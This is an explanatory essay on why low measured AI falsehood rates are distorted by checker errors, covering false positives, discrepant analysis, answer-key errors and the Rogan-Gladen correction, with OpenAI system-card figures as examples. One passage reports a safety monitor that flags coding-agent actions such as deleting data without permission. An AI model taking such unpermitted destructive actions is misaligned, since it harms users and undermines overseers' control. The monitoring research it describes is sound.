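Survey researchers faced this problem long before language models. In 1997, David Hemenway, a health-policy researcher, examined an estimate that Americans used guns in self-defence about 2.5 million times a year, based on a telephone survey in which a little over 1% of respondents reported such a use. If the true share is far below 1%, almost all respondents had no such use to report, and the only mistake they could make was to report one. If about 1% of them did so because they misremembered dates, exaggerated or joked, their false reports would account for most of the estimate.

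Stephen Ansolabehere, Samantha Luks and Brian Schaffner made a similar argument in 2015 about a claim that many non-citizens vote in American elections. The claim relied on a few hundred self-described non-citizens in a very large survey. If only 0.1% of 19,500 citizens tick the wrong box, about 20 citizens join the non-citizen group, and many of them will have voted. The researchers compared the answers of people interviewed in two different years and concluded that the likely rate of non-citizen voting was zero.

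The same arithmetic applies to content moderation when a language model does the checking. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. It shows that if 0.1% of views go to such content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. If the model caught every violation, the measured rate would be twice the true one, and if it caught 90% of them, the measured rate would still be 90% too high.

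The company's engineers therefore write the grader's instructions to minimise false positives, subject to a minimum sensitivity. When a sudden rise in the measured rate sets off an alert, the grader labels the same sample again, and experts review the flagged items that contribute most to the estimate before anyone accepts the rise as real. As a rule of thumb, Dobi and colleagues account for false positives once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, when roughly one flag in ten is wrong.

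They add that experts usually find the false positives to be borderline material, so even an inflated rate reflects something users would dislike. The same defence can apply to some claims wrongly marked false, such as a vague statement that could mislead a reader. It does not apply when the checker rejected a correct figure because it found an old page. Pinterest counts borderline items as measurement errors anyway, because its rate is supposed to follow the written policy.

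### Published rates for GPT-5

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 come from two graders. On prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, a grader with web access marked 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as wrong. On public question sets graded by o3, OpenAI measured 0.7% for questions about concepts, 0.8% for questions about specific objects such as people and places, and 1.0% for biographies. In all these tests, gpt-5-thinking could browse the web.

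The 75% agreement with human checkers applies only to the first grader, and it does not imply a false-positive rate of 25%, which would make a measured rate of 4.5% worthless. As long as a checker flags false claims at least as often as true ones, the measured rate p cannot be lower than the false-positive rate f. Sampling error aside, the first grader's false-positive rate on gpt-5-thinking's claims was therefore at most 4.5%, and o3's on the questions about concepts was at most 0.7%.

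The 25% disagreement does not measure the grader's error rate. Some disagreements are human mistakes. The figure also combines claims that only the grader flagged with claims that only the humans flagged, which have opposite effects on the measured rate. And it depends on which claims the humans received, which OpenAI does not describe.

The claims seem unlikely to have been a random sample. The highest of the four rates that OpenAI published for this test was 12.9%, for GPT-4o. In a random sample of these models' claims, the grader alone could have flagged at most 12.9%. To reach 25% disagreement, the humans must have flagged at least another 12.1% that the grader had passed. That is possible but fits poorly with OpenAI's finding that the grader tended to identify more of the real errors. The 75% agreement would be easier to explain if the sample included extra flagged claims or if people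 could give more than two verdicts.

An invented sample shows how far apart the figures can be. Suppose that the humans received equal numbers of flagged and passed claims, rejected 46% of the flags and found errors in 4% of the passed claims. The overall disagreement would be 25%. If every human verdict was right and the same shares applied to 100,000 ordinary claims by gpt-5-thinking, the result would be:

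| | Really false | Really true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the grader | 2,430 | 2,070 | 4,500 |
| Passed by the grader | 3,820 | 91,680 | 95,500 |
| Total | 6,250 | 93,750 | 100,000 |

The grader's false-positive rate would be 2.2%, not 25%. Nearly half its flags would be wrong, yet the true rate would be 6.25%, higher than the measured 4.5%, because the grader would miss more falsehoods than it wrongly flagged. If the humans were instead wrong in every disagreement, the measured rate could be exactly right. So an agreement figure alone doesn't show whether a published rate is too high or too low.

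The public figures are likewise consistent with a range of true rates. A grader that never flagged a true claim but missed half the falsehoods would report 0.8% for a model with a true rate of 1.6%. A grader that caught 90% of falsehoods but wrongly flagged 0.62% of true claims would report the same 0.8% for a model with a true rate of 0.2%. OpenAI gives no error rates for o3 as a grader that would help readers tell these cases apart.

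Readers also cannot tell how much of the gap between 4.5% and about 1% comes from the questions, because OpenAI changed the prompts and the grader together. Real users' questions may be harder than those in the public test sets. But a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 3.8% false-positive rate would also produce a measured rate of 4.5% for a model whose true rate was 0.8%.

The comparison with o3 is more informative. OpenAI reports that gpt-5-thinking made over five times fewer errors than o3 on the public sets. If the false-positive rate were the same for both models, this ratio would understate the improvement. But o3 graded both models' answers. It may be less likely to detect mistakes that it would make itself, which would make o3 look better than it is, or more likely to reject correct statements about facts it has not learned, which would make gpt-5-thinking look worse. Web access should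 reduce both effects, although OpenAI does not report a test of either.

### Later system cards and their warnings

By December 2025, reported rates below 1% extended to prompts based on real use. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking with browsing had an error rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law, finance and current news. OpenAI again used a model grader, and its description of the test gives no error rate for the grader. *Introducing GPT-5.2*, also from OpenAI, acknowledges that the models used to detect errors "may make errors themselves". At a measured rate of 1%, readers can be sure that most of the flagged errors are real only if the grader's false-positive rate is below about 0.5%.

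The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, contains a more specific warning. OpenAI took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had GPT-5.5 write new final responses. A judge model then checked for several kinds of deception, including "fabricated facts". GPT-5.5 had a higher rate in this category than GPT-5.4 Thinking, but OpenAI suspected that removing the identifying details had caused false positives, perhaps more for one model than the other. OpenAI does not explain how. A model might repeat or fill in a detail removed from the user's message, and the judge model might then label it as fabricated.

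If the false positives affected the two models differently, the comparison fails as described above, and even the direction of the change is uncertain. The card also includes an apparent decline that OpenAI traced to the test itself. On a set of difficult prompts about hate, the share of responses judged acceptable fell from 94.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI found that the low score came from requests to translate hateful text, and that translating such text does not break its rules.

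OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reported another increase in fabricated facts. The company did not consider it a high risk because the overall rate was very low and the judge for this category was "known to have lower precision". Even a judge that rarely makes mistakes will have low precision when fabricated facts are rare, so low precision does not show that the judge is unusually bad. Low precision alone does not explain the increase either, because a steady false-positive rate adds about the same amount to both models' rates. The increase must come from chance, a real change or a judge that makes more false positives on the newer model's responses. OpenAI did not list this increase among the statistically significant changes, so chance is a plausible explanation.

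The card also gives much lower rates for other kinds of unwanted output. OpenAI estimated that its grader would flag 8.6 of every 100,000 responses by GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, for harassment. It cautioned that such labels may lack precision for rare behaviours but still indicate the direction of a change. For at least half of these flags to be correct, the grader could wrongly flag no more than about 4.3 acceptable responses in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need to run the grader on about 70,000 independent responses known to be acceptable and get no false positives.

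Low precision can also hide the size of a real change. The card reports that the rate of disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, an increase of 40%. If 0.03 percentage points of each figure were false positives, the true rate would have doubled from 0.02% to 0.04%. OpenAI's significance test accounts for chance variation in the number of flags, but not for false positives.

OpenAI checks these forecasts against real use after a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast rates and those measured later. But the same graders produced both sets of rates, so a grader that wrongly flagged 20 in every 100,000 responses both before and after release would still make the forecast look accurate. The results show that the simulation predicts the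 graders' labels in real use, but they do not test whether those labels are correct. Williams and colleagues state that the grading procedures "have been validated but may be imperfect".

For factual errors, OpenAI's recent cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra concentrated on conversations in which users had reported a mistake. The list of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) has no other test under hallucinations. Selecting such conversations raises the true rate, so false positives matter less. At a true rate of 20%, the checker in the running example has a precision of 96%. This makes the set better suited to comparing models, though not to estimating rates in ordinary use.

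The GPT-6 Astra card does include a very low rate for a different problem. OpenAI had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 programming tasks and used a monitor to look for actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's continuations (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) at the two highest severity levels. If it had wrongly flagged 0.03% of acceptable continuations, about 16 of each model's flags would be false positives, and Sol would have about three times as many real cases as Astra instead of about twice as many.

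The monitor's highest level is for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Neither model received such a flag in this test, and OpenAI says that only false positives and artificial cases made to test the monitor have ever triggered this level. Every flag at this level from real use has therefore been wrong, as the formula predicts when the true rate is at or near zero.

### When the measured rate is zero

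A measured rate of zero rules out frequent false positives, since any would have appeared as flags, but it doesn't rule out missed falsehoods. In the formula, p can be zero either because no claims are false or because the checker has a sensitivity of zero, and there is no way to tell which from the rate alone.

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated assistant that takes food and drink orders. An automatic quality check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects, including problems with the contents of the basket and with confirming orders.

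The final pass-or-fail verdict depended only on whether the assistant crashed, failed to reply or broke a fixed rule. The judge model's opinion of quality had no influence on it, so the zero did not show that the judge had missed the problems. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected fault in 125, but the final check passed all 220. The example is therefore good evidence that an evaluator has to test the whole procedure that produces the published number, but weak evidence about how well model graders detect faults. The same thing could happen to a falsehood rate if a grader noted an error in its explanation but the program counting errors read only a different field.

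Human reviewers in the study also missed problems. Two people independently read 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of those Zhang and colleagues concluded that one reviewer had found a real defect that the other had missed. When a reviewer almost never raises a false alarm, misses can distort the measured rate more than false positives do, even if defects are fairly rare.

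Planting known falsehoods among the claims can show whether a checker found no errors because the model made few or because the checker missed them. If the checker catches none of the planted falsehoods, its zero is not evidence that the model's rate is low. If it catches about 90% of them and flags none of 10,000 independent claims from the model, the true rate is probably below about 0.03%, provided that the planted falsehoods are as easy to catch as the model's own.

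## Rechecking the claims that were marked false

The cheapest remedy for false positives is to check every flagged claim a second time, against a stricter standard of evidence. When a model makes few false claims, checkers flag few claims, and those include all the false positives that inflate the rate. In the example of 10,000 claims with 50 falsehoods, the first checker flagged 145. Niwa and colleagues paid $7.50 per claim for three verdicts. At that price, rechecking the 145 flagged claims would cost about $1,100, compared with $75,000 for all 10,000.

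### What a second check removes

A perfect second check would confirm the 45 real falsehoods and clear the 100 true claims wrongly marked false, so the measured rate would fall from 1.45% to 0.45%. That is below the true rate of 0.50% because the five falsehoods that the first checker missed are not rechecked.

A real second checker also makes mistakes. If it is as likely to recognise the falsehoods that the first checker caught as any others, the measured rate after both checks is

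p = Se₁·Se₂·π + f·g·(1 − π),

where Se₁ and Se₂ are the two sensitivities, f is the first checker's false-positive rate and g is the share of its false positives that the second checker confirms. The benefit depends mostly on g. The table shows two second checkers that are each as accurate as the first, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. One errs independently. The other relies on some of the same misleading pages, so 60 of its own 100 false positives are claims that the first checker also wrongly flagged.

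| Second check | Real falsehoods still flagged | True claims still flagged | Measured rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 100 | 1.45% | 31% |
| Perfect | 45 | 0 | 0.45% | 100% |
| Independent errors | about 41 | 1 | 0.42% | 98% |
| Shared misleading sources | about 41 | 60 | 1.0% | 40% |

With shared sources, the measured rate is still twice the true one, although the second checker labels 99% of true claims correctly.

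Each imperfect recheck also clears a few real falsehoods, and a stricter standard of evidence clears more. The recheck is still worthwhile when false claims are rare, because the independent checker removes 99 false positives and wrongly clears only four or five falsehoods. If 20% of the claims were false, the same recheck would lower the measured rate from 18.8% to 16.2%, further below the true rate.

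Rechecking also restores the ratio between two models' rates. True rates of 0.8% and 0.2% gave measured rates of 1.71% and 1.18%, but a perfect recheck would give 0.72% and 0.18%, which has the same four-to-one ratio as the true rates. The evaluator has to recheck both models' flags, because a developer who rechecked only the new model's flags could report a fall from 1.45% to 0.45% even if the new model were identical to the old one.

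### Keeping the second check independent

Running the same grader again is a poor second check because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Medical laboratories have the same problem. In *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department*, researchers repeated their genetic test on every sample where it had disagreed with the comparison method, and got the same result each time. A different laboratory method still failed to confirm some of the positives, so the repeats showed that the test was consistent but not that its results were correct.

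A second checker that only resembles the first is harder to judge. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* covers studies that used genetic follow-up tests to resolve disagreements between a genetic test panel and older methods. Its authors expected the follow-up to agree with the panel. It generally did when only the panel had found a pathogen, but when only the older methods had found one, it agreed with them more often than with the panel. Tests that use similar methods don't always make the same errors, but confirmation from a similar test is still weaker evidence than confirmation from a different one.

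For factual claims, the second checker should run a new search and look for the original source of a figure, not another page that repeats it. The checker also needs the full answer, to catch claims that lost their meaning when the text was split, and should reach a verdict before seeing the first one. Mixing in some unflagged claims helps, because a checker who receives only flagged ones knows the first verdict. A strict standard for marking claims false will also clear many contested claims. The evaluator should count those separately, because clearing them changes the definition of a falsehood.

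*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a recheck of claims that a strict automatic verifier had marked false. Four AI agents wrote 1,440 memos about companies from their official filings, and the verifier compared 77,272 claims with the same filings. It marked a claim "refuted" only if a passage about the same company, period and measure directly contradicted it. It refuted 1,063 claims (1.4%), and people reviewed 200 of these and confirmed 188 (94%). If the same share holds for the rest, the rate falls only to about 1.3%, and the verifier wrongly refuted about 0.08% of all claims.

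This is good evidence that a published rate near 1% can consist mostly of real errors, at least when a fixed set of documents defines what counts as an error. It provides no evidence about false claims that the verifier missed. The verifier labelled between 5% and 11% of each agent's claims "unverified", and Luo and colleagues warn that statements about events after the reporting period often risk getting that label. They also describe a review of claims labelled "verified", but the paper has placeholders instead of results.

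### Why reviewing only disagreements misleads

Evaluators also often use a second set of labels to measure how accurate a checker is. They compare the checker's labels with human labels, review the claims on which the two differ, and correct whichever label was wrong. Reviewing only those claims misses every error that the checker and the humans share, though it seems to save work.

Medical researchers call this method discrepant analysis, or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and an older, imperfect one on all patients, then use a third test, the resolver, where the results differ. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives an example of how the method can mislead. Of 220 patients, 51 have the condition. The two tests agree on 211 patients (95.9%) and differ on nine, and a perfect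 resolver matches the new test on eight of the nine. If investigators change the older test's results to match the resolver's, agreement rises to 219 of 220 (99.5%), and the new test seems to detect 45 of 46 cases, a sensitivity of 98%.

The new test's real sensitivity is 86%, because it detects 44 of the 51 cases. Both tests gave the same wrong result for seven patients, missing six cases and giving one healthy patient a positive result. Nobody retested these patients. The new test was right about 212 patients, or 96.4%, so the original agreement figure was closer to the test's accuracy than the revised figure was.

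The revised agreement can't be lower than the original, because a review can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The FDA points out that settling the disputes by coin toss would also raise it. In the chlamydia study, as usually happens, the genetic test's figures rose after the researchers resolved the disagreements, with specificity going from 88.6% to 93.6% and precision from 71.0% to 84.3%.

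Alula Hadgu and other statisticians criticised discrepant analysis in the 1990s. Its defenders replied that relying on a poor reference test can be worse. *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates* examined genetic tests for chlamydia, with cell culture as the reference. Culture can miss infections that the genetic test finds, so some correct positives are counted as false. The paper found that discrepant analysis left only a small bias in specificity, generally less than culture alone did. Which method gave the less biased estimate of sensitivity depended on how specific culture was.

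Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) concluded in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* that discrepant analysis always raises the estimates, but that either the original or the revised figure may be closer to the truth, depending on which errors the two tests share.

Both can happen in the same set of claims. Suppose a human checker also labels the 10,000 claims, catches 30 of the 50 falsehoods and wrongly flags 50 true claims. The grader also wrongly flagged 20 of those true claims.

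| | Really false | Really true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 27 | 20 | 47 |
| Only the grader flags | 18 | 80 | 98 |
| Only the human flags | 3 | 30 | 33 |
| Neither flags | 2 | 9,820 | 9,822 |

The evaluator could take the human labels as correct, or first have a perfect reviewer settle the 131 disagreements. The estimates for the grader would be:

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Precision |
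|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels taken as correct | 59% | 1.0% | 32% |
| After review of the disagreements | 96% | 0.8% | 45% |
| Correct values | 90% | 1.0% | 31% |

The review brings the estimate of sensitivity much closer to the truth, as defenders of discrepant analysis would hope. But it makes the other two estimates worse, because it counts the 20 shared false positives as real falsehoods. It also gives an estimated rate of falsehood of 0.68%, when the true rate is 0.50%.

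Reviewing only one side of the disagreements has a similar effect. Checking only the 33 claims that the human alone had flagged would remove 30 apparent misses and raise the grader's estimated sensitivity to 94%. Checking only the 98 claims that the grader alone had flagged would turn 18 apparent false positives into correct flags. Either review can improve the grader's figures but cannot lower them.

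Rechecking all 145 of the grader's flags avoids this problem for false positives, because it includes the 47 that the human agreed with. The reviewer would find 45 real falsehoods and calculate the precision correctly. Estimating sensitivity also requires checking some claims that neither the grader nor the human flagged, but a random sample is enough. An evaluator who has reviewed only the disagreements can still report the findings, as long as the accuracy figures are left unchanged. For example, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for joint infections, describes the follow-up of disputed samples but does not use it to recalculate the test's performance.

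### Disputed labels in SAFE and at OpenAI

Jerry Wei and colleagues did an early and influential review of this kind for SAFE, the search-based checker they introduced in 2024. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of claims. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE to be right in 76.

This is good evidence that SAFE was right more often than those annotators. With 100 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 84%. Applied to the 28% of claims in dispute, this implies that the annotators were wrong on about 21% of all claims and SAFE on up to 7%, not counting any errors they shared.

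SAFE's accuracy would be 93% only if every label on which it and the annotators agreed was correct. If 5% of those labels were wrong, its accuracy would be about 90%. The 76% also combines disputes in which SAFE rejected a claim with disputes in which it accepted one, so it doesn't give a false-positive rate. The result also doesn't carry over to harder material. When Huang and colleagues ran SAFE on sentences from research reports, with the newer GPT-4.1 as its model, its accuracy was 55.9%.

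OpenAI published less about its own review. It found that the GPT-5 grader tended to catch more of the real errors than the human checkers did, which supports the view that the human labels were a poor reference. But OpenAI did not say how many disagreements its staff inspected or how often the grader was right.

A grader can find more errors than people do and still raise many false alarms. Suppose the staff had inspected 100 claims that only the grader flagged and found 40 real errors, and inspected 20 that only humans flagged and found 10. The grader would have found four times as many additional errors as the humans, but 60% of its disputed flags would be wrong. The human checkers also judged only claims that the grader had extracted, so a false statement it failed to extract could not appear as a disagreement.

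Huang and colleagues estimated the accuracy of their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, on the SciFact dataset. Its verdicts matched the published labels on 159 of 188 claims (84.6%). After reviewing the other 29, they raised the number of verdicts counted as correct to 178 (94.7%). They counted the 159 matching verdicts as correct without reviewing them. If eight of those were wrong, the accuracy would be about 90%.

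### DeepFact's audit-then-score procedure

Huang and colleagues turned the review of disagreements into a regular way of maintaining reference labels, which they call audit-then-score:

1. Experts label every claim and record their reasons. This is the first version of the benchmark.
2. A model, called the challenger, judges the same claims. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
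3. An auditor, either an expert or another model, compares the two explanations and accepts the challenger's only if its evidence or reasoning is stronger.
4. The accepted changes produce a new, numbered version of the benchmark, and the researchers score the challenger against that version.

In the experiment, the experts first worked alone and then audited three challengers in turn, each intended to be stronger than the last. They knew that either their own labels or the challenger's could be wrong, but they didn't know how good each challenger was. Their accuracy on the 143 hidden test claims rose from 60.8% before the audits to 80.4% after the first, about 86% after the second and 90.9% after the third. The three audits together took 34.5% of the experts' time, about half as long as the first round of labelling.

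A breakdown of the first audit shows what happened to the hidden claims. The paper gives percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Expert's first label | Challenger | Expert's label after the audit | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 16 |

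When the challenger disputed their labels, the experts corrected 32 mistakes and kept 19 labels that were already correct. They also wrongly changed four correct labels, about one in six of the correct labels it disputed.

The table also shows how often the expert and the challenger were wrong together. If verdicts are reduced to supported or unsupported, they agreed on 80 claims and were both wrong on 16 of them, or 20%. The audit corrected none of the 16. The share would be much lower in ordinary text, because most of the hidden claims contained planted errors, but it shows how unsafe it can be to assume that agreed labels are correct. New challengers can reopen such claims by disagreeing with the label. The number of wrong labels fell from 28 after the first audit to 13 after the third.

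The hidden claims can reveal some wrongly accepted revisions, as the four lost labels show. But 120 of the 143 contain a planted error and only 23 are supported, so they are much better at detecting an auditor who accepts false claims than one who rejects true claims. An auditor who marked every hidden claim unsupported would score 84%. The final score of 90.9% means 130 correct labels, so the experts caught at least 107 of the 120 errors, a sensitivity of at least 89%. They accepted between 10 and 23 of the supported claims, so their specificity could be anywhere from 43% to 100%.

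This is the more important weakness when the falsehood rate is near zero. If the audits had made the experts readier to reject claims in general, their score on the hidden set could have risen even as their false-positive rate rose. Separate scores for supported and unsupported hidden claims would show whether this happened, if the set contained several hundred supported claims.

To limit gradual drift, Huang and colleagues plan to have experts audit the benchmark again whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts. They also tried a rule that accepted a revision only if a human and a model auditor both agreed. It raised accuracy after the second audit from about 86% to 88% but lowered it after the third, from 90.9% to 90.2%, because it also blocked some good revisions.

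### Errors in answer keys

Many tests of factual accuracy compare a model's answers with a fixed answer key. When the key is wrong, the test marks a right answer as wrong, which has the same effect as a false positive. If 3% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will have a measured error rate of 3%.

OpenAI estimated roughly the same error rate for SimpleQA, its 2024 set of short factual questions. The company had another person answer 1,000 of the questions and then inspected the answers that differed from the key. Like any review of disagreements, this could not find a wrong answer if the key and the new answer both came from the same web page. An error rate of this size hardly affects the 40% hallucination rate that OpenAI reported for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA without web access, but it would matter a great deal for a model with a true rate of 1%. In 2025,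 Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set of 1,000 questions, after removing duplicates and unreliable answers.

Answer keys for harder questions contain more errors. In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, audited the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers. The exam's creators later reviewed a similar group of subjects and arrived at about 18%. Even when experts do the checking, the measured error rate depends on who they are and what they count as a contradiction.

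*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reviewed 98 errors on the exam's physics questions and attributed 86 to the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. One model's average score rose from 47% to 73% after the corrections. On another set, PRISM-Physics, the grader caused 48 of 74 errors, the benchmark 26 and the model none, so correcting the answer key alone would have left most of the wrong marks in place.

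Reviews like these usually begin with questions that strong models get "wrong". This finds errors in the answer key efficiently, but it misses popular mistakes that appear in both the key and the models' answers, because those answers are marked correct and nobody has a reason to recheck them.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists and asked for numerical answers, so that no model grader had to decide whether two formulas were equivalent. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 right. With only 50 problems, each error in the answer key lowers a perfect system's score by two percentage points, which equals Astra's entire measured error rate.

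After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, and they widened the answer key to accept the AI systems' choices. This is fair if a question has more than one correct answer, though it can only raise scores. The numerical answers are hard to guess, so a system is unlikely to have matched a wrong key by chance. But some of the physicists had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the key and a model's answer could still contain the same mistake.

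## Correcting a rate with known sensitivity and specificity

An evaluator who knows a checker's sensitivity and specificity can correct the measured rate without rechecking individual labels, because those two figures determine how many misses and false positives the checker will produce on average. The method comes from epidemiology. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gave the correction now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

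The evaluator measures the checker's error rates by running it on a calibration set of claims that already have reference labels. Assuming these labels are correct, the evaluator estimates sensitivity from the claims labelled false and specificity from those labelled true.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The measured rate is p = f + (Se − f)π, where f = 1 − Sp. Solving this for π gives

π = (p − f) / (Se − f) = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

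In the example of 10,000 claims with 50 falsehoods, a checker with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flagged 145. The corrected rate is (0.0145 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or 0.51%. It would be exactly 0.50% if the expected 144.5 flags were not rounded to 145.

The numerator subtracts the expected false positives, which are 1% of the 10,000 claims, or 100, leaving 45 flags. Dividing by 0.89 scales the 45 up to account for the falsehoods that the checker missed. The divisor is 0.89 rather than 0.90 because the 1% was subtracted from all the claims, including the 50 false ones, which cannot produce false positives.

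Statisticians call the denominator, Se + Sp − 1, Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags true and false claims equally often and so gives no information about the true rate. Between these extremes, a one-point rise in the true rate raises the measured rate by only J points. Dividing by J undoes this shrinkage but also magnifies any error in the numerator. With a J of 0.89, errors grow by only 12%. VERISCORE, with 77% sensitivity and 37% specificity on research reports, has a J of 0.14, so correcting its rates would multiply errors by about seven.

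### When the estimate is negative

The formula requires the checker's real false-positive rate, but the evaluator has only an estimate of it. Suppose the checker flags ten of 500 known-true claims instead of the expected five. The estimated f is then 2%, and the corrected rate is (1.45% − 2%) / 0.88, or −0.6%. In this example, about one in six calibration sets of 500 known-true claims would give a negative estimate.

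A negative estimate can also be a sign that the calibration set does not match the claims under test. A checker that flags 1.45% of a model's claims cannot be wrongly flagging 2% of the true ones. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, call such combinations of rates incompatible and advise leaving them out when trying a range of plausible error rates. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, suggest it may be better not to correct the rate until the reason for the negative estimate is clear.

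Evaluators usually set negative estimates to zero, since the true rate can't be negative. This brings each of those estimates closer to the truth but pushes the average up, because the estimates that are too high stay as they are. With 10,000 tested claims and 500 known-true claims, a model that never made a false claim would get an average corrected rate of about 0.2%. An evaluator who corrects the rate separately for each topic should therefore keep the negative values until after averaging.

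Setting negative limits to zero can also make an interval far too narrow. If the evaluator treats the estimated f of 2% as exact, the only remaining uncertainty is in the measured rate, which has a 95% interval from 1.2% to 1.7%. Both limits are negative after correction, so the evaluator sets both to zero, and the published interval is the single value 0%, which excludes the true rate of 0.5%.

Flor and colleagues tested several methods on almost a million simulated data sets. The traditional intervals, most of which treat sensitivity and specificity as exact, contained the true rate much less often than the intended 95%. They were also the shortest, especially for data sets with a negative estimate. However, the simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%. The study is therefore good evidence against the traditional intervals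 in general, but weaker evidence about how well the alternatives work near zero.

### Why specificity matters most

At low rates, sensitivity and specificity have very different effects on the corrected result. The table shows a measured rate of 1.45% corrected under different assumptions about the checker.

| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.0% | 0.51% |
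| 80% | 99.0% | 0.57% |
| 70% | 99.0% | 0.65% |
| 90% | 99.2% | 0.73% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 0.28% |
| 90% | 98.5% | −0.06% |

A small error in sensitivity changes the corrected rate by π / J times the size of the error, and a small error in specificity changes it by (1 − π) / J times. At a true rate of 0.5%, the second multiplier is 199 times the first, because there are 199 true claims for every false one. At that rate, an error of 20 percentage points in sensitivity changes the corrected rate less than an error of 0.2 percentage points in specificity.

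Five false positives among 500 known-true claims give an estimated false-positive rate of 1%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. The corrected rate is about 1.25% at the lower limit of that interval and negative at the upper limit. So even if the measured rate and the sensitivity were known exactly, the evaluator could say only that the true rate lies between zero and about 1.25%, which hardly improves on the uncorrected 1.45%.

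Edwards and colleagues give a real example with an even smaller calibration set. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. A separate validation study had used the test on 221 people known to have HIV and only 32 known not to have it, and one of the 32 tested positive. The corrected prevalence estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Without that one false positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%.

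### How many known-true claims are enough

Even if a checker flags none of m independent true claims, the upper 95% bound on its false positive rate f is about 3 / m. The probability that all m claims pass is (1 − f)ᵐ, which equals 5% when f is about 3 / m, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. To show that false positives add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the measured rate, the evaluator needs about 3,000 verified true claims with no false positives.

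A checker's false-positive rate, f, has to be well below 0.1% for the checker to be likely to pass that test. A checker with an f of 0.05% would produce no false positives in 3,000 claims only 22% of the time, and one with an f of 0.01% would do so 74% of the time.

If the checker does make false positives, the evaluator can still subtract them, but needs to know their rate precisely. Estimating f to within d either way, with 95% confidence, takes about

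m = 1.96² × f(1 − f) / d²

known-true claims. For an f of 1% and a d of 0.1 percentage points, this is about 38,000. An f of 0.1% would need about 3,800. A less accurate checker is therefore much more expensive to correct, even though the formula works equally well for both.

At Niwa and colleagues' price of $7.50 per claim, labelling 38,000 claims would cost $285,000, nearly four times as much as labelling all 10,000 in the example. Calibrating a checker this precisely is worth the money only if the evaluator can reuse the error rates in many other evaluations. It also requires very accurate reference labels. If one in a thousand of the supposedly true claims were really false and the checker caught it, the estimated f would rise by 0.1 percentage points.

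### The variance and its three parts

Call the number of known-true claims in the calibration set m_T and the number of known-false claims m_F. If the claims are independent and the samples are reasonably large, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m_T + π² Se(1 − Se)/m_F ] / J².

The first part is the sampling error in the measured rate. The second comes from uncertainty in the specificity, and the third from uncertainty in the sensitivity. In the running example, with 500 known-true and 100 known-false claims, the second part accounts for 93% of the total and the third for about 0.1%.

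| Claims under test | Known-true claims | Known-false claims | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.52 points |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.50 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.52 points |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 0.21 points |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 100 | 0.14 points |

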